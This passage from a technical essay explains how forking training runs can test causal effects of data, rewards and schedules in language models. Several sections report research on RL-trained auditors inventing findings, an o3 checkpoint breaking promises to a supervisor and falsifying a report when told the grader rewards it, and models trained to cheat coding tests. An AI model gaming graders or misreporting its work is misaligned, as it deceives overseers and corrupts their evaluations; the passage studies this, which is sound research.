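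With more than two options, this method can cause unnecessary mismatches. If the probabilities of three tokens are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in one arm and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the other, the boundaries between them move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.6. A shared u then gives different tokens 20% of the time, although only 0.1 of the probability has moved from the first token to the third. Giving each token its own random number avoids this dependence on the order of the list. The program adds Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. The noise depends on the prompt, the answer number, the position and the candidate token, which keeps the draws synchronized between the arms.

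Synchronization lasts only until the first different token. After that, the two models are continuing different texts, so the same random numbers no longer serve the same purpose. If one answer begins with an extra word, every later draw also applies to a different place in the sentence. The chance that two answers still match depends on their length and on how often the arms choose differently:

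| Chance of a different choice at each token | Match after 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | After 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | Almost never |

Forks that share token draws start each new answer with the same draws, so short answers can remain closely matched for many updates. Long chains of reasoning will soon differ between forks almost every time. Sharing the prompts and their order may still remove some noise, and a pilot can measure how much. The pilot can also compare shared and separate token draws at the planned horizon, since different answers can still receive the same score.

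### The extra state to restore

A reinforcement learning checkpoint needs everything in an ordinary one, plus several components that may live in separate programs:

| Component | What the experimenter should save |
|---|---|
| Reference model | The exact earlier model that a penalty keeps the policy close to |
| Value model, if the method uses one | Its weights and optimizer state, since its predictions of future reward affect every update |
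| Replay buffer | Stored and unfinished answers, their token probabilities, and the version of the weights that produced them |
| Environments | Their current states and random seeds |
| Grader | Its code or model version, instructions, time limits and sampling settings |
| Inference engine | Its software version, number format and sampling settings |

Some of these errors look harmless, such as using the branch-point model as the new reference after a restart. The penalty then starts at zero and pulls the policy towards the branch point instead of the original reference. If both arms have this error, the comparison between them is fair, but its results apply to a different training recipe.

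The inference engine is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the weights directly. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two engines give to the same tokens at the same weights. The average difference was small, but for some tokens the difference reached 1.0, meaning that one engine gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. Yu and colleagues found much larger differences in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses.

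*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates three sources of mismatch:

- The sampler may use older weights than the trainer. This gap grows as the policy changes.
- The two engines may round numbers differently. This gap stays roughly constant during training.
- The sampler may exclude unlikely tokens but report probabilities from before the exclusion.

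*QaRL* (2026) also uses separate ratios for the change in policy since sampling and the difference between engines. Logging both ratios in each arm would show whether the treatment has changed the mismatch. For example, if the treatment makes answers longer in a system that samples and trains at the same time, they would take longer to finish, so more of them could come from outdated weights. The added mismatch is part of the treatment's total effect in that system, but it may disappear in a system that waits for every answer before updating.

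Both arms also need the same correction settings. In one of Yu's tests, leaving out a safeguard against rounding error in the cap lowered average accuracy from 34.78% to 29.02%, a drop larger than many treatment effects.

### Arms that differ in their reward

The simplest reinforcement learning fork changes the reward and lets both arms sample freely. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, one for how concerning the findings were and the other for whether the auditor identified a behavior the researchers had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to produce alarming findings artificially or to state conclusions it had not established. A reward that compared two investigations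 of the same target was harder to exploit.

The comparison between the planted-behavior reward and the pairwise reward is the most informative, because the auditor trained on the concerningness reward had ordinary production models as targets and so differed from the others in its tasks as well as its reward. Rosu and Wang found that they had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false accusations rare. With half of its training on such targets, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

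Comparing arms trained on different rewards requires an outcome measure that neither reward defines. An auditor that invents findings would get a high concerningness score, so a rise in reward in the arm trained on that score wouldn't show that it had become a better auditor.

Both the training scenarios and the reward can affect the outcome of a run. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for beneficial traits, improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the scenarios, researchers can train a control arm on the same scenarios but reward general helpfulness instead.

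### Branching from four stages of an o3 run

Researchers can also fork a reinforcement learning run to test what the model has already learned from it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) branched from four checkpoints of one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model had come to care about what its grader rewards, even where its users or developers want something else.

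From each checkpoint, they trained pairs of copies on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy might read that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code on tasks that didn't mention these preferences. The grader gap is

rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

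A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Earlier versions of the method described only one party's preference, but models often assumed that other parties agreed. Describing two parties with opposing preferences removes that ambiguity. The contrast between treated arms also cancels effects that both sets of documents share, as in Speck and Shepard's comparison of two biographies.

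Højmark and colleagues tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing each combination in both directions took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favor of the grader rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, while gaps between the other parties changed little. The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

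They then tried the method on honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish the work without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

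The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap on a second task, in which the model had an incentive to falsify a regulatory report. Each rate in the table comes from about 300 attempts.

#### Whether reinforcement learning caused the trend

The paired copies at each checkpoint start out the same but get different documents, so a difference in their behavior is good evidence that the documents caused it. It is weaker evidence that the documents worked only by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, because they could also differ in other ways, such as how believable they are.

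The late checkpoint descends from the early one, so the trend between them means that something in the intervening training changed how the model responds to the documents. Later models might simply absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. But the gaps between the other parties stayed flat, which counts against a general improvement of this kind, and Højmark's team examined several such explanations and found none adequate. Comparing the checkpoints still can't show which part of the training was responsible. The model might have become more sensitive to graders because of the reward, or because the tasks exposed it to a lot of text about tests and scoring.

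There was also only one original run. For every pairing with the grader, the team calculated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had increased, but that figure reflects uncertainty from the sampled answers, not variation between training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The models and training differed, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect isn't universal.

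Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provide further evidence. In Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In its version of Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the unmodified model. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the reward-hacking models had received extra training.

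A fork could do so by starting from the early o3 checkpoint and continuing in three arms. The first would use the normal reward. The second would use the same problems but shuffle the scores among the answers to each problem, so that the scores carried no information about quality. The third would train by imitation on the first arm's successful answers. If the grader gap grew only in the first arm, that would support the claim that learning from reward causes it. If it also grew in the third, the content of the successful answers might be enough to cause it. Measuring the gap would require a second fork at the end of each arm, to train a pair of copies on the documents.

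### Predictions that forks could test

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Measuring these pressures would let researchers test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. Forks could test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more diverse training makes a model more likely to seek reward, meaning that it reasons about what will be rewarded and aims for that. In that work's toy model, reward-seeking can take over even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. When starting probability and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking takes over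 from those where it doesn't.

To test this, an experimenter could train one arm on four environments and another on forty, with the same number of answers and updates in each arm. A single set of four might include a badly written grader, so each pair of arms should draw its environments at random from a common pool. The experimenter could then compare the arms' grader gaps on tasks that neither had seen. Repeating the experiment from checkpoints with different initial rates of reasoning about the grader would test whether diversity can make up for a low starting probability.

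Another prediction concerns traits that spread because they accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to split the change in a trait's average level into two parts. Selection is the change that occurs because answers with the trait become more or less common, and transmission is the change that occurs because the same answers come to show the trait more or less strongly.

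Suppose a quarter of a model's answers end with a summary, and these score 0.8 on average and the rest score 0.4, so the overall average is 0.5. If each kind of answer became more common in proportion to its score, the share with a summary would rise to 0.25 × 0.8/0.5 = 40%, even if summaries did nothing to improve the answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this idea with features of a model's internal activations. It kept the relevant part of the network fixed, which made the transmission part of the Price equation zero, and trained the rest for 20 steps on grade-school math problems. A feature's correlation with reward before training predicted whether its level rose or fell, but not the size or exact course of the change. This prediction is the informative result, because the Price equation itself holds by definition.

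That correlation is still observational, because a feature may rise along with something else that the reward favors. An experimenter could fork the run and remove the correlation in the treated arm by averaging the scores of answers with and without summaries separately, then subtracting the matching average from each answer's score. Good answers of each kind would still score above bad ones, but summaries would no longer go with higher scores. If the correlation drives the increase, the share of summaries should stay near 25% in the early updates. A sham arm could divide the answers into two groups at random and shift their scores by the same amounts, to check that adjusting scores doesn't itself stop summaries from spreading.

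## Carrying a fork's result over to whole training runs

Suppose the run in the river example lasts 100,000 steps. Editing 300 documents over 2,000 of those steps lowered the probability of the right river by 0.11, measured immediately afterward. A developer deciding whether to edit such documents throughout the dataset needs to know the effect on the finished model. The developer can't get this by multiplying 0.11 by the run's 50 stretches of 2,000 steps, because that gives a drop of 5.5, and a probability can't fall by more than 1. The model may learn the fact from other documents, the effect of an early edit may fade before the run ends, and the same edit may have a larger or smaller effect at another stage of training or in a larger model.

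### Critical periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, showed that whether bad data does lasting harm can depend on when it is used in training. They trained image classifiers on pictures blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then switched to sharp pictures for 160 passes through the data, as many as the control received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times the control's.

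Blurring the data for longer also exposes the network to more blurred data, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which the blur always lasted 40 passes and only its starting point varied. The network was most sensitive at around pass 30, while it was still improving quickly. Later windows did little or no lasting damage, so an experimenter who forked only from a late checkpoint would have concluded that blurred data is harmless.

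The severity of the change didn't reliably predict its lasting effect. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered once the data returned to normal. Replacing the pictures with pure noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, apparently because a network trained on blurred pictures learns to ignore fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures. The critical period also appeared at a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer, so a falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds early sensitivity even in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, with greater sensitivity in deeper ones.

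In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested how the timing of helpful data affects a language model. The data came from an artificial task in which the model reads instructions to add and remove items from a stack, then lists what is left. They inserted a short phase of training on this task after a 135-million-parameter model had trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a fixed budget of text. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on questions that require linking several facts.

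Starting with the stack task gave the largest gain, up to 3.9 points on one benchmark. Inserting it partway through gave smaller gains, and inserting it at the end gave none on average. The gain from starting with it lasted through billions of tokens of ordinary text, although language-modeling loss was about the same with and without the stack task. A researcher who forked the finished model would have missed the benefit, and so would one who forked an early checkpoint but measured only the loss.

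Some skills have no critical period. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) varied when speech models began training on a second language. Models that started later tended to distinguish its sounds better, the opposite of the pattern usually reported in people.

### Comparing forks from different checkpoints

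Even the results of Shinnick and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the model's stage of development. A model trained on the stack task first has its whole text budget left to build on what it learned, while a model trained on the task last has none. In general, a fork at step 80,000 differs from one at step 10,000 in at least four ways: the model is more mature, the learning rate is usually lower, fewer steps remain, and the model has already seen more documents on any given topic.

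Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, show how much the learning rate alone can matter. With AdamW, the final weights are approximately a weighted sum of all the updates made during training. The weight on the update from step i is

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1}λ) × (1 − η_{i+2}λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ is the weight decay and T is the last step. The learning rate at step i sets how much the update counts at first, and weight decay then shrinks it at every later step. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 74% of an update remains after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. If the learning rate suddenly drops to a hundredth of its value, an update just after the drop gets about a hundredth of the weight of one just before it.

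An update can also lose its usefulness while it is still present, because the other weights have changed around it. Bergsma and colleagues therefore discount early updates when they use this formula to predict how well a finished model retains each part of its training data. In a separate experiment, they tested whether useful data helps most where retention is best, measuring retention by the finished model's loss on its training batches. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and placed the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. Under all three learning-rate schedules they tried, the text helped most in the part of training with the best retention. When the rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, that was before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, it was the last tenth. The best time to introduce the data therefore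 depended on both the schedule and the maturity of the model.

Comparisons of starting times often vary the dose too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began adding safety-oriented text after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run. The model that started at 60% trained on the altered mixture for only 240 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models straight after pretraining. With a search method that drops continuations the model is likely to flag as harmful, starting at 0% worked best. These results can help someone choose when to start, but they don't separate the effect of starting later from the effect of seeing less safety text. An experiment could separate the two by giving every arm the same number of safety examples in windows of equal length.

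#### A crossed design

To separate maturity from learning rate, the experimenter can run every checkpoint at every learning rate. The entries in this invented example are average paired differences, and each control uses the same learning rate as its treated arm:

| | Learning rate 0.0003 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoint at step 10,000** | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| **Checkpoint at step 80,000** | −0.10 | −0.04 |

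At the same learning rate, the two checkpoints differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. If the original schedule used a learning rate of 0.0003 at step 10,000 and 0.0001 at step 80,000, two ordinary forks would have given −0.12 and −0.04, and the mature model would have looked only a third as sensitive. Most of that apparent change would have come from the schedule.

This takes eight continuations for each set of random draws. Changing the learning rate itself disturbs training, so each checkpoint should first be trained at its new rate on ordinary data until training settles. The experimenter can then save a new checkpoint and start the arms from it.

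The other two differences need their own controls. To equalize the remaining steps, the experimenter should give every fork the same horizon and, if the learning rate decays before the measurement, the same decay. Every fork should also train on the same batches after the branch point, and these should be new to both checkpoints. To equalize earlier exposure, the experimenter can use invented facts that neither checkpoint has seen. To measure the effect of that exposure, they can teach copies of both checkpoints half of the facts before forking, then compare the two halves.

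### The Pythia pronoun experiment

An early forking experiment on language models shows how much a result from late in training can leave unresolved. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a family of language models with their intermediate checkpoints and exact data order. To test whether the pronouns in the training text affect gender bias, they took models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, about 7% of the run. They restored the optimizer state and repeated the rest of training on the same data, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also made the same swap over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of the run.

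They measured bias with WinoBias, which tests whether a model favors the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation, and CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether it assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to less stereotyped versions. The swap lowered the WinoBias score at every size, and the largest model went from favoring stereotyped pronouns to favoring the opposite. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased before the swap. The models did only marginally worse on a general language test.

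This is good evidence that the last 7% of pretraining can change a model's pronoun preferences, even after 279 billion tokens of ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that the models' stereotypes faded. All the swaps replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, so the models may have come to favor feminine pronouns everywhere. On a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female occupations, a model that always chose "she" would score 50%, which looks unbiased. Swapping pronouns in both directions at random, as Sellam and colleagues did with BERT, avoids this problem.

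The experiment also can't show how swapping pronouns earlier in training would affect the model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that bias scores in OLMo 2 1B rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining and then levelled off. If the Pythia models behaved similarly, the swap changed a preference that had formed long before. Swapping pronouns only at the start might prevent the bias from forming, or the bias might still appear later, when the model trains on ordinary text. Comparing the 7% and 21% reruns doesn't settle this, because the 21% rerun both started earlier and contained three times as much altered text.

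A better test of earlier data would swap the pronouns from 21% to 14% before the end of training, then return to the original text. The model would train on swapped text for as long as in the 7% rerun, and the remaining 14% of training would show whether the change lasts. Repeating the test on other original runs would also be important, especially for narrow outcomes. Across ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Yahia and colleagues found that overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 percentage points, but scores for physical-appearance bias spanned 19.44.

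### How long an effect lasts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked what happened to invented facts after a model had learned them. They wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started from checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and restored the optimizer and schedule each time.

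Each model saw 40 of the passages once, 40 ten times in identical form, and the last 40 ten times in different wordings, with repetitions 100 steps apart. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on ordinary text for another 1,500. Chang and colleagues tested them on 1,800 unfinished sentences. Some were copied from the passages, some were paraphrased, and some required combining several statements.

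The probability of the right ending jumped after each exposure and then fell. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but no larger at later checkpoints. Forgetting followed a simple pattern. If R is the share of the peak gain that remains, then between times t₁ and t₂ after the peak,

change in R ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For repeated passages at the middle checkpoint of the larger model, the constant a was about 0.25, so the model lost about a quarter of the original gain with each tenfold increase in time. By the fitted line, 85% of the gain remained after 10 steps, 60% after 100 and 30% after 1,500.

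One experiment can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on when the effect is measured. A researcher could report after 10 steps that language models retain most of what they learn from new documents, and after 1,500 steps that they forget most of it. Comparisons between treatments can change too. Identical repetition raised the probabilities more than varied wording did at first, but by about step 2,000 the two had similar effects. Speck and Shepard's inserted passage also went from clearly learned to undetectable. Plotting the effect against the horizon avoids having to choose between such conclusions.

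The extrapolated line reaches zero after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. The measurements stopped after about 6 billion tokens, so forgetting could slow down or speed up after that.

#### Did the late checkpoint forget more slowly?

For repeated passages, the latest checkpoint seemed to forget more slowly than the others. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its learning rate, which had fallen to 0.0001 from 0.00028 at the early checkpoint. When they continued all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the advantage disappeared. However, they also cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 in that experiment to save compute. In another experiment, they used the small batch but kept each checkpoint's own starting learning rate. The table gives the values of a for sentences copied from repeated passages, where a larger value means faster forgetting:

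| Learning rate | Batch size | Early checkpoint | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint's own | 2,048 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Same for all | 128 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Each checkpoint's own | 128 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The late checkpoint has no advantage in the last row either, although its learning rate was still the lowest. The smaller batch may have been enough to remove the advantage, but the runs in that row also started with fresh optimizer state, so the batch size may not be the cause. Continuing all three checkpoints at one learning rate with the original batch size would settle the question.

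#### Traces that a test can miss

A model may retain traces of a treatment even after its test score has returned to normal. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies speech models that are no longer trained on their first language. Early exposure left lasting structure inside the models, which could support later learning, even when it left no measurable skill. To check for such traces in a fork, the experimenter can wait until the effect has faded, train both arms on the same new material, and see whether the treated arm learns it faster.

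What a treatment teaches probably affects how long its effect lasts. An image classifier uses fine detail in nearly everything it learns later, so training keeps building on the ability to see it, whereas nothing in OLMo's later training depends on what it was taught about the government of Mars. Exact memorization may follow another pattern. Biderman and colleagues counted the training sequences that their 12-billion-parameter model could continue word for word, and found them spread evenly through the run. Perhaps many of these sequences also occurred elsewhere in the data, which would make the position of any one copy less important.

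### Short cooldowns for rating data

Developers of large models use forks to choose data, because training a full model on every candidate dataset would cost too much. They often run each branch as a cooldown, a short final stretch of training in which the learning rate falls to zero. One branch includes the candidate data and the other uses the usual mixture. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Llama 3 team rated datasets by running 40-billion-token cooldowns from a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters.

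The cooldown makes small differences easier to see, and it can reveal that others were temporary. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares models trained with four peak learning rates, each branched after 300 billion tokens. Higher rates had given worse training losses up to that point, but the losses were equivalent after a cooldown of 50 or 100 billion tokens. Comparing losses only before the cooldown would have made the higher rates look worse than they were.

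Ostapenko and colleagues tested whether the length of the cooldown matters. From one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, they ran cooldowns of six lengths between 2.1 and 75 billion tokens, with 10% of the data from the source under test. They compared each with a cooldown of the same length on the usual data. For medical knowledge, web text rephrased by a language model did better than ordinary web text selected by a quality filter in short cooldowns but worse in longer ones, possibly because the rephrased text was less varied. Most conditions had only one seed, so the exact crossover point is uncertain. Still, a developer who ran only a short cooldown could have paid for billions of tokens from the less effective source.

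Cooldown data can also raise a test score because of its format. When Ostapenko and colleagues added multiple-choice questions to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, the model did much better on multiple-choice medical tests. Its score didn't visibly improve when they tested the same subject by comparing the probabilities of possible continuations. The Wikipedia arm served as a sham control because it had the test's format without the medical content.

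It is less clear how well these ratings predict the value of data in a full run. The rankings changed within 75 billion tokens, and full runs now often use trillions. A cooldown also tests data late in training, when the model may benefit from different material than it does early on. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found that, in the Pythia models, literary text was better aligned with the path to the final weights early in training, and scientific and technical text was better aligned later. This evidence is observational, but it suggests that a late cooldown could undervalue literature as early training data.

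The effect of data depends on where in the schedule it appears, even when it is meant for the end of training. Bergsma and colleagues note that Llama 3's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did no better on a set of math problems after finishing its training on similar ones. Their predicted curve for that run suggests that the problems came too late, when the updates were too small to have much effect. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small language model, describes late-stage variants that help to separate the effect of data order from that of the learning rate. One shuffles the data and decays the learning rate as usual, another keeps the decay but puts the data in a planned order, and another keeps that order but finishes at a constant rate. Adding a branch with shuffled data and a constant rate would show whether the planned order helps more when the final updates are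 larger.

A developer can check the method by rating several sources with cooldowns, training a small model from scratch on each, and comparing the rankings. Three sources are too few, because two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five sources.

### Changing the size of the model

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) found that an effect of early training data can shrink with scale in one setting and persist in another. They trained small image classifiers on pictures with random labels and then mostly on correctly labeled ones. The random labels did lasting harm to narrow networks but almost none to wide ones. They also trained language models on code, math, German or Finnish for the first half of training, and mostly on English for the second. At 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters,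 these models ended with a higher English loss than models trained on English from the start.

The contrast may be partly because Harwani and Zheng gave the larger language models more data, so those models' spare capacity didn't grow as it did in the image classifiers. In the language comparison, models that began with English also saw about twice as much English as those that began with code, which could explain at least part of their advantage. Harwani and Zheng argue that each half was long enough for training largely to converge. Training a new model on the second half alone would be a stronger check. If it matched the models that began with code, then the early code did no harm and those models did worse because they saw less English.

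Other results have carried over between model sizes. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained models with 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters on different sequences of code and text. At both sizes, models that moved from a code-rich mixture to mostly text did better on natural-language tasks, but worse at programming, than models trained on equal parts code and text throughout.

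When the claim is about timing, the second model needs a comparable schedule as well as a different size. Bergsma and colleagues summarize how long updates last by

τ = 1/(ηλT)

which is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, τ is 0.33 for a run of 100,000 steps and 0.033 for a run of a million. A treatment 20% of the way through would leave a much fainter trace in the longer run, even if the models were identical. When Bergsma and colleagues matched τ and the number of tokens per parameter, models with 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters retained data from each part of training in a similar pattern.

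### A checklist for generalizing

These checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Continue the existing arms on ordinary data until the horizon is at least ten times the length of the treatment, then give both the same cooldown. Report the effect at every horizon.
2. Fork from at least three branch points, including one before the behavior forms. Match the learning rate, horizon and later data, or cross the learning rate with the checkpoint.
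3. Repeat the main fork on a second original run with a different initialization and data order, to see whether the result was peculiar to the first.
4. Repeat it at a second model size, preferably several times larger or smaller, with τ and the number of tokens per parameter matched.
5. If possible, train a treated model and a control from scratch with the same seed, applying the treatment for as long as the claim requires. A smaller model will do if the effect held at both sizes.

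Before starting the runs from scratch, the experimenter should write down the effect predicted from the forks. Suppose the forks suggest that editing every river document will lower the final probability by 0.30, and that the difference between an edited and an unedited run has a standard deviation of 0.04 across pairs. A single pair with a difference of −0.05 would be strong evidence against the prediction. If the predicted fall were only 0.05, the difference in a single pair could easily be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.03, so one pair would provide little evidence about whether the prediction was right.
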